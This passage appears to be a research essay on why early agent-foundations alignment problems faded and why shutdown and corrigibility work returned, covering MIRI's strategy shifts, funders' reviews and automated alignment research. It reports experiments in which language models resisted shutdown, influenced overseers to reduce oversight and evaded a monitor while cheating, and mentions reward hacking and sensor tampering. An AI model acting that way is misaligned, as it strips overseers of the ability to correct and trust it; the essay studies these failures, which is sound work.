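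An agent that maximises the average blocks the button. Thornley's agent instead compares the two actions separately for each time of shutdown. Leaving the button alone is better by one point in both columns, so the agent doesn't block it. Thornley expects resistance always to use at least a little time or energy, and if so, this rule always counts against resisting.

The same rule makes the agent reckless. If stealing earns more than honest work in the first hour but will probably get the agent shut down, the agent steals, because it ignores how stealing affects its chances of staying on. Thornley argues that this is unavoidable, because an agent that gave up stealing to avoid shutdown would disable its shutdown button for the same reason. People can at least shut down an agent that steals and retrain it to care about honesty.

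### Tests and objections

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried to train such preferences into very simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks. Their agents collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid 32 times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same run length. If two lengths are available and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds, its third reward is multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by about 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent can't remember earlier rounds, its best strategy is to choose at random.

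The trained agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for choosing evenly between run lengths on grids they had never seen, while ordinary agents scored 0. The trained agents also collected 74 per cent of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for ordinary agents. A small language model trained on written versions of the task chose the long run in 436 of 1,000 new cases and the short run in the others, while its ordinary counterpart always chose the long run.

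In a further test, which came closer to real resistance, the models could earn more by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. Ordinary models did so 91 per cent of the time and the specially trained ones 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but a system that undermines its overseer in nearly half of all cases is not safe to rely on. The 47 per cent rate is roughly what one would expect from a model that has learned to pick a length at random. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such agents will act as though they could not affect the chance of shutdown if they meet some further conditions. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether trained agents meet those conditions.

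Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems don't show shutdown to be difficult in the cases that matter most. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down could similarly change what an agent wants, either by warning it that carrying on would be disastrous or because it cares about following requests. Thornley had anticipated part of this objection. He doubts that anyone could verify that an agent had learned an aversion to resisting shutdown in general, rather than just to the methods of resistance that came up in training. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish how much a trained agent will care about requests, which only experiments can settle.

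Thorstad also objects that the approach makes agents perform worse. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent collects 100, while an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues give both agents the maximum score for usefulness because they compare the coins collected only with those available in the chosen run, a limitation they acknowledge. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in realistic settings, where an agent that treats its chance of shutdown as fixed can still make long-term plans.

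Others have proposed different solutions. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down and making shutdown its reward for useful work. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) rewrites an agent's goal so that the agent accepts changes. In one experiment, language models wrote code knowing that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When prompted to pursue the rewritten goal, they stopped trying to evade shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the off-switch game's idea that a robot should be unsure what people want.

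The revival is small. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links six research agendas to the difficulty of corrigibility and 24 to the fragility of human values. The revived work is also narrower than the original problem. Thornley's definition covers shutdown but omits the requirements that an agent repair its shutdown button and build only agents that obey shutdown commands. The requirement about building agents matters for any agent that can start copies of itself. The problem is still unsolved by the 2015 standard, though research on it is progressing again.

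### What brought it back

One possible reason for the return is that people can see a model resist shutdown. Language models did so in several recent experiments, though the settings were artificial and Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. Visible failures also seem to have revived interest in side effects, once agents began deleting things. But the ELK contest drew many entries even though nobody had caught a trained model hiding a stolen diamond. Thornley also started before most of the shutdown experiments, although he cited earlier findings that language models sometimes expressed a wish to avoid shutdown.

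A plain name may have helped a little, since "shutdown" needs less explanation than "Vingean reflection" or "corrigibility". But "side effects" is just as plain, and work on a general measure of them still stalled.

Developers now have a practical interest in the answer. In September 2026, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires the company's models to accept shutdown. The draft was not yet in use for training, and requiring models to accept shutdown doesn't provide a way to make them do it. Value learning similarly became part of ordinary training because companies needed models that did what users wanted. Demand from developers can't explain why Thornley began three years before Microsoft's draft, but it may help the work last.

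Logical uncertainty is an imperfect comparison with corrigibility, because researchers had solved its idealised form and so had less reason to return to it. The problem of trusting smarter successors is a closer match. Like corrigibility, it was left open and has become more relevant in practice, now that AI systems help build their successors and may reason about their own training. However, only a few people have resumed formal work on it.

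One difference is that Soares and colleagues listed their requirements and showed which ones their best attempt failed, whereas the researchers working on successors couldn't say clearly what was wrong with their own attempts. A philosopher new to the shutdown problem could go through the assumptions one at a time and ask which to drop. But precision can't fully explain why corrigibility returned, because the five-and-ten problem is at least as precise, and work on logical counterfactuals stalled anyway.

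## Institutions, funding and beliefs about timing

Work on corrigibility revived after a philosopher from outside MIRI took it up. Most of the mathematical problems on the 2014 agenda depended more on MIRI, which employed many of the people working on them. When MIRI's leaders changed their minds about how much time was left before advanced AI arrived, those problems lost support, whether or not anyone had learned anything new about them.

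### Four tests for a good problem

Soares and Fallenstein mainly chose problems that they considered tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment and unsafe to delegate to machines.

Soares and Fallenstein used "tractable" to mean concrete enough for people to make progress immediately. They were less sure that anyone could solve the problems completely. Their caution was justified, because researchers found an idealised answer to logical uncertainty within two years but did not come close to one for logical counterfactuals.

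A problem was "uncrowded" if few others were studying it and ordinary AI research might never solve it. Most of the mathematical problems would still meet this definition. But when few researchers study a subject, few people can judge the results, and this became a difficulty when MIRI needed money.

"Focused" meant that a solution would help people align AI systems in particular, not just make them more capable. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that a theory of logical uncertainty might do both, but argued that it would help alignment more. Their reason was that designers can only judge a practical shortcut by intuition if they don't know what it is supposed to approximate, but outside reviewers were not convinced.

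The delegation test assumed that AI systems would eventually do much of the research. People could safely leave computer vision to a capable automated engineer, even one that saw badly at first, but they could not trust an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers to design agents that accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein also thought it risky to hand over a task that nobody understood. Someone who had never heard of probability theory, for instance, could hardly tell a machine to find "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims". OpenAI took almost the opposite approach in its 2023 superalignment plan, which relied on an automated researcher.

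### Twelve reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project run by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered recommending a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year, and the grant would have paid for four to six more researchers.

MIRI submitted five recent papers and results, four about logical uncertainty and one about systems that reason about themselves. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Nobody reviewed any work on corrigibility, value learning or ontology identification, so the verdict doesn't cover those problems.

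Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on reflection in a theorem prover, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

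Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 instead. It thought its judgement might be wrong, because MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and because Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about them longest, tended to view MIRI most favourably. It also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on the subject for fear of being associated with it.

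MIRI (2016) published its own summary, calling the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answered them one by one. He agreed that two of the papers were not very compelling on their own, but he valued them because the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. No outside academic had reviewed that result, because it was not yet written up and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

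One reviewer doubted that the theory was about safety at all. A system that never recognizes a certain kind of pattern could be perfectly safe if its confidence is well calibrated, so a proof that a system will eventually recognize the pattern seems to be about capability. Another reviewer expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it was useful. Soares agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, but argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that would fail even in ideal form. That is a fair point about rules that approximate a known ideal, but a trained network may not approximate any ideal that people have written down.

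Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He thought aligning a very capable system would be much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI came first. MIRI later tested the second belief.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. This makes the bad reviews weaker evidence against the work, but it also means outsiders had no quick way to find out if MIRI was wrong.

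In 2017, Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that mature work on highly reliable agents would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He also took it as a bad sign that few AI researchers advocated MIRI's theory, though he acknowledged that philosophers had also mostly ignored MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was good philosophy.

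Dewey still wanted someone to do the work, because nobody besides MIRI was likely to, and thought MIRI was about the right size for it. That year Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Dewey and Christiano had reviewed the result in 2016 after a presentation, but the outside academics had seen only the steps leading up to it, which is a poor way to judge theory. The new review mainly changed Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's technical quality, and the funder remained sceptical that the research would prove valuable.

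### MIRI changes course

MIRI had already changed its strategy several times by then, as MIRI (2024) recounts in its mission and strategy update:

| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality |
| About 2003 to 2006 | The alignment problem, then called "Friendly AI" |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with good reasoning and risks to human survival |
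| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the new field of alignment get started |
| 2017 to 2020 | New research directions that needed more engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan |
| Since 2023 | Policy and public communication |

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares described the research directions MIRI began in 2017. Its researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. They wanted the alternative to be about as widely applicable but to produce systems that people could understand and align. MIRI didn't expect it to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or convenience. The staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and no longer published research by default.

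Keeping research private makes it harder to tell whether a problem has faded. Soares mentioned he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about agents that build successors like themselves. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but added that he was no longer putting much time into papers. Outsiders can't build on a solution they haven't seen, and when Demski and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025, they started from an observation Stuart Armstrong had made in 2013.

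The new programme lasted about three years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had done it badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive.

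MIRI was scaling back the directions begun in 2017, not the 2014 agenda, and its work on agent foundations continued. But in 2021 and 2022 MIRI kept the small agent foundations team at the same size and made no effort to expand it.

In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and communication over research. It had become more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), development needed to stop "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward".

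At the end of June 2024, Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left MIRI to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time. One reader found the decision odd, arguing that the point of a halt is to use the extra time and that somebody would need to have research ready. A MIRI staff member, who personally thought it was good for the research to exist, replied that the leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep supporting it. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for more than a month, had applied for grants without success so far, and was asking readers for donations.

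### Money and people

Lack of money doesn't explain why the problems faded before 2020. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and its research team had grown to about 20. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, though it was never convinced by the research. Logical uncertainty and decision theory disappeared from the machine-learning agendas while MIRI, the main organisation behind them, was growing quickly, although most of that growth went into other projects.

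MIRI had more trouble finding suitable people. In 2018 it explained that it had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Its new directions were attractive partly because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. Other organisations that wanted to expand their safety teams could hire straight away if they worked on problems that involved training neural networks, because universities and companies were teaching large numbers of people to work with them.

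Safety research at the major conferences grew so fast that agent foundations could lose most of its share of the field without anyone leaving it. New researchers only had to go where they could find supervisors and publish, which was mostly in machine learning.

Support from a large company could also be short-lived. OpenAI formed its superalignment team in 2023 to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, but disbanded it less than a year later after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Work on scalable oversight continued because researchers at several other companies and universities were also pursuing it, whereas agent foundations had far fewer research groups outside MIRI.

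Value learning and corrigibility were also studied early on at a second institution, Stuart Russell's research centre in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's advisers found these problems more promising than MIRI's theory of reliable agents. Value learning later became part of ordinary training, and work on corrigibility resumed in philosophy. This fits the idea that a problem is more likely to last if several kinds of institution can support it. But people in several institutions may have taken up these problems because they were better problems, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

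### The keys under the streetlight

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks the field selects for easy problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024, he compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends those months on AI debate, in which two systems argue and a person judges them. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. It is easier to see that Bob is producing something than to measure whether his work makes a disaster less likely. If this happens often enough, the field ends up made up mostly of researchers like Bob.

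A third researcher, Carol, never really tries the hard problem. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders how people could check on the AI without trusting those sensors. She sees no way to start, so she returns to an easier problem and justifies the choice afterwards. She may say that partial progress is useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest.

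Wentworth partly blames recruitment through student clubs. He thinks people need roughly the skills of a physics PhD to see how to start on the hard problems, and he wants them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He also suspects that AI companies prefer theories of safety that allow them to keep racing.

Wentworth admits that easy problems could turn out to be the right ones to work on. His selection argument explains how useless work could spread, but doesn't show that the popular work is useless. He assumes it is and refers readers elsewhere for the case. He also treats the usual defences of easier work as rationalisations, which makes his theory hard to refute, because a researcher with a good reason for starting small would sound just like Carol.

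The older theorists were arguably subject to the streetlight effect too. Tractability was one of MIRI's four tests. Soares told the reviewers that MIRI stated its problems in logic mainly because mathematicians had already built good tools for it, and that until better tools came along, "we're forced to use the tools we have on hand". This is a reasonable way to do mathematics, but it can also lead researchers to favor problems that suit their tools over more important ones.

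A stronger reply is that the field left abstract theory too late. Open Philanthropy's advisers warned in 2016 that the theory was unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded quickly, which it then did. Ngo and colleagues were still complaining in 2022 that the arguments about risk had little connection to modern machine learning. On this view, researchers who had spent those six years learning how networks behave would have been much better prepared for ChatGPT. This is persuasive for problems that trained systems visibly have, such as reward hacking, but it doesn't address Wentworth's point about problems that won't show up until systems are more capable, which he thinks matter most.

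The history of the faded problems only partly fits his theory. Impact measures came with small games, benchmarks and scores that a graduate student could improve, yet work on them stalled. Interpretability research grew despite its difficulty. Eliciting latent knowledge fits better, since many proposals in its contest shared the same flaws.

Wentworth bases his explanation on three invented researchers and his own impressions of the field. A study could test it against the other explanations by following several hundred newcomers from their first project onwards, recording what they worked on, whether they made progress and whether funders renewed their grants. If he is right, people should mostly leave hard problems after getting stuck, and funders should reward output even when independent judges consider the problem unimportant. Training programmes and funders probably have many of the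 necessary records.

### Too little time for theory

In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein thought their research would be useful "in ten years or in one hundred years". MIRI's leaders became less relaxed about timing, and in 2018 they wrote that "haste is essential". MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Nine years is much longer than the two that researchers took to answer the first agenda's question about logical uncertainty, but MIRI's leaders thought the remaining problems were much larger.

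Timing explains well why MIRI stopped supporting the work, since its leaders gave that reason in both 2020 and 2024. But it is a poor explanation of why Amodei and colleagues left the same problems off their 2016 list, because they preferred problems that were ready for experiments, and that preference would be sensible even if advanced AI were 50 years away.

David Manheim defended mathematical research in 2023, soon after OpenAI announced its superalignment plan. He conceded that agent foundations was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, but pointed out that nobody knows how much time there is and that governments might slow development. Even if ordinary methods aligned the first generally intelligent systems, people would still have to deal with much more capable ones later. Many experimental projects were also studying problems that theorists had described years before.

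Manheim's best argument is that supporting agent foundations wouldn't take much away from language-model research, because many of the mathematicians working on the theory couldn't do equally good work on language models, and language-model research was no longer badly short of money. Theory is also cheap, since it needs few programmers and little computing power. This is a good case for funding a small amount of theory, but it doesn't show that any particular theoretical problem is worth solving.

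A reader of MIRI's 2024 update objected to its pessimism on different grounds. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the core problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader also argued that a lack of steady progress doesn't prove a subject is hopeless, since physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein made it unnecessary. That is true, but many more problems have never had a sudden breakthrough.

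If beliefs about timing were the main reason people left theory, those who expect advanced AI soon should be less likely to work on theory than colleagues with similar skills who expect it later. A yearly survey of researchers' forecasts and topics could test this by showing whether their forecasts change before their topics do. The order matters because people may also adjust their forecasts to suit the work they already prefer. MIRI's poll can't settle the question because it gave only overall figures, not a breakdown by topic.

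### Whether deep learning made the assumptions false

Researchers dropped the Löbian obstacle, taken literally, because it was about a kind of AI that nobody built. This explanation is simpler, but it is harder to apply to the period as a whole, because in 2016 MIRI and its critics already agreed that practical AI systems would probably not reason by formal proof.

Researchers disagreed about whether basic research could lead to a different kind of AI before ordinary machine learning produced advanced systems. MIRI tried to do this in its 2017 to 2020 programme, but its leaders gave up on it. Deep learning therefore removed one important reason for theoretical work, which was to supply the foundations for a system that people designed. Researchers could still hope that the theory would help them understand trained systems, but that was a weaker case, and MIRI had rarely made it in detail.

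If the problems faded because they didn't apply to the systems of the day, researchers should return to them as systems start to act over long periods, deal with copies of themselves and help build their successors. They have returned to corrigibility and built new benchmarks for side effects. But hardly anyone has taken up logical counterfactuals, even though companies now run many copies of one model at once. The problems probably faded partly because they didn't apply to existing systems, but becoming more relevant hasn't been enough to revive them all.

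Dewey had expected something similar in 2017. He thought that if a lack of basic theory left people exposed to serious failures, some informative failures would probably occur early, and researchers who cared about alignment would notice and return to theory. There have since been plenty of failures, but most researchers responded with better tests, monitoring and training. Either these were not failures that theory could help with, or people who have spent their careers training networks don't think of theory when something goes wrong.

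### New support for theory

Theory has regained some support since MIRI withdrew. Wentworth was encouraged by ILIAD, a 2024 conference on theoretical alignment research, where he met people who seemed able to make progress on hard problems. The conference met again in 2025. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that invited proposals in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, among other subjects. It started with about £15 million (about $20 million), roughly twelve times what MIRI spent in 2015.

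Most of this money won't go to the problems on the 2014 agendas. Complexity theory, for instance, can help with scalable oversight by showing when a person with limited time can check the work of a more capable system. A complexity theorist can apply for a grant without knowing what Vingean reflection is. Naturalized induction and logical counterfactuals may benefit if some of the newcomers become interested in them, but nobody has set aside a comparable sum for them.

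Before the team left MIRI, one outside reader drafted an open letter against the decision, because theoretical research might be critical once AI systems could help with it. After talking to the team, the reader decided that it would be better off with its own organisation and began helping it find one. If AI systems can soon do years of mathematics in weeks, short timelines are a weaker reason to abandon a half-finished theory.

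### Giving the work to machines

AI agents can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to reduce, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and saw the resulting scores. A separate test, hidden from the agents, measured whether the improvements carried over to new situations.

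The best method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison was unfair to the people because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so the same budget would cover many more attempts by agents.

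Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure. They excluded tasks where people would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one, and gave eliciting latent knowledge and scalable oversight as examples. An automated researcher can be dangerous on such tasks because its mistakes may get past the people checking its work. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had a similar reason for not wanting to delegate their problems.

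Automation could therefore strengthen the streetlight effect Wentworth describes. If agents can make rapid, cheap progress on any problem with a benchmark, companies will have even more reason to concentrate on those problems. Automation could also weaken the effect by freeing people to work on whatever the agents can't do.

Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof checker can verify a proof as objectively as a benchmark can measure a trained model's performance. AI systems that prove difficult theorems could work on any faded problem that somebody has stated precisely enough. They might extend Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to cases where a new model predicts better than the old one, or look for the weakest conditions under which an agent accepts shutdown. People would still have to decide whether the theorem addressed the right question.

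For several of the old problems, the hard part was deciding what would count as a good solution. A theorem prover could have produced more constructions for an AI to trust a smarter successor, but researchers would have had to work out what they wanted from such a construction before they could tell whether any of them was better.
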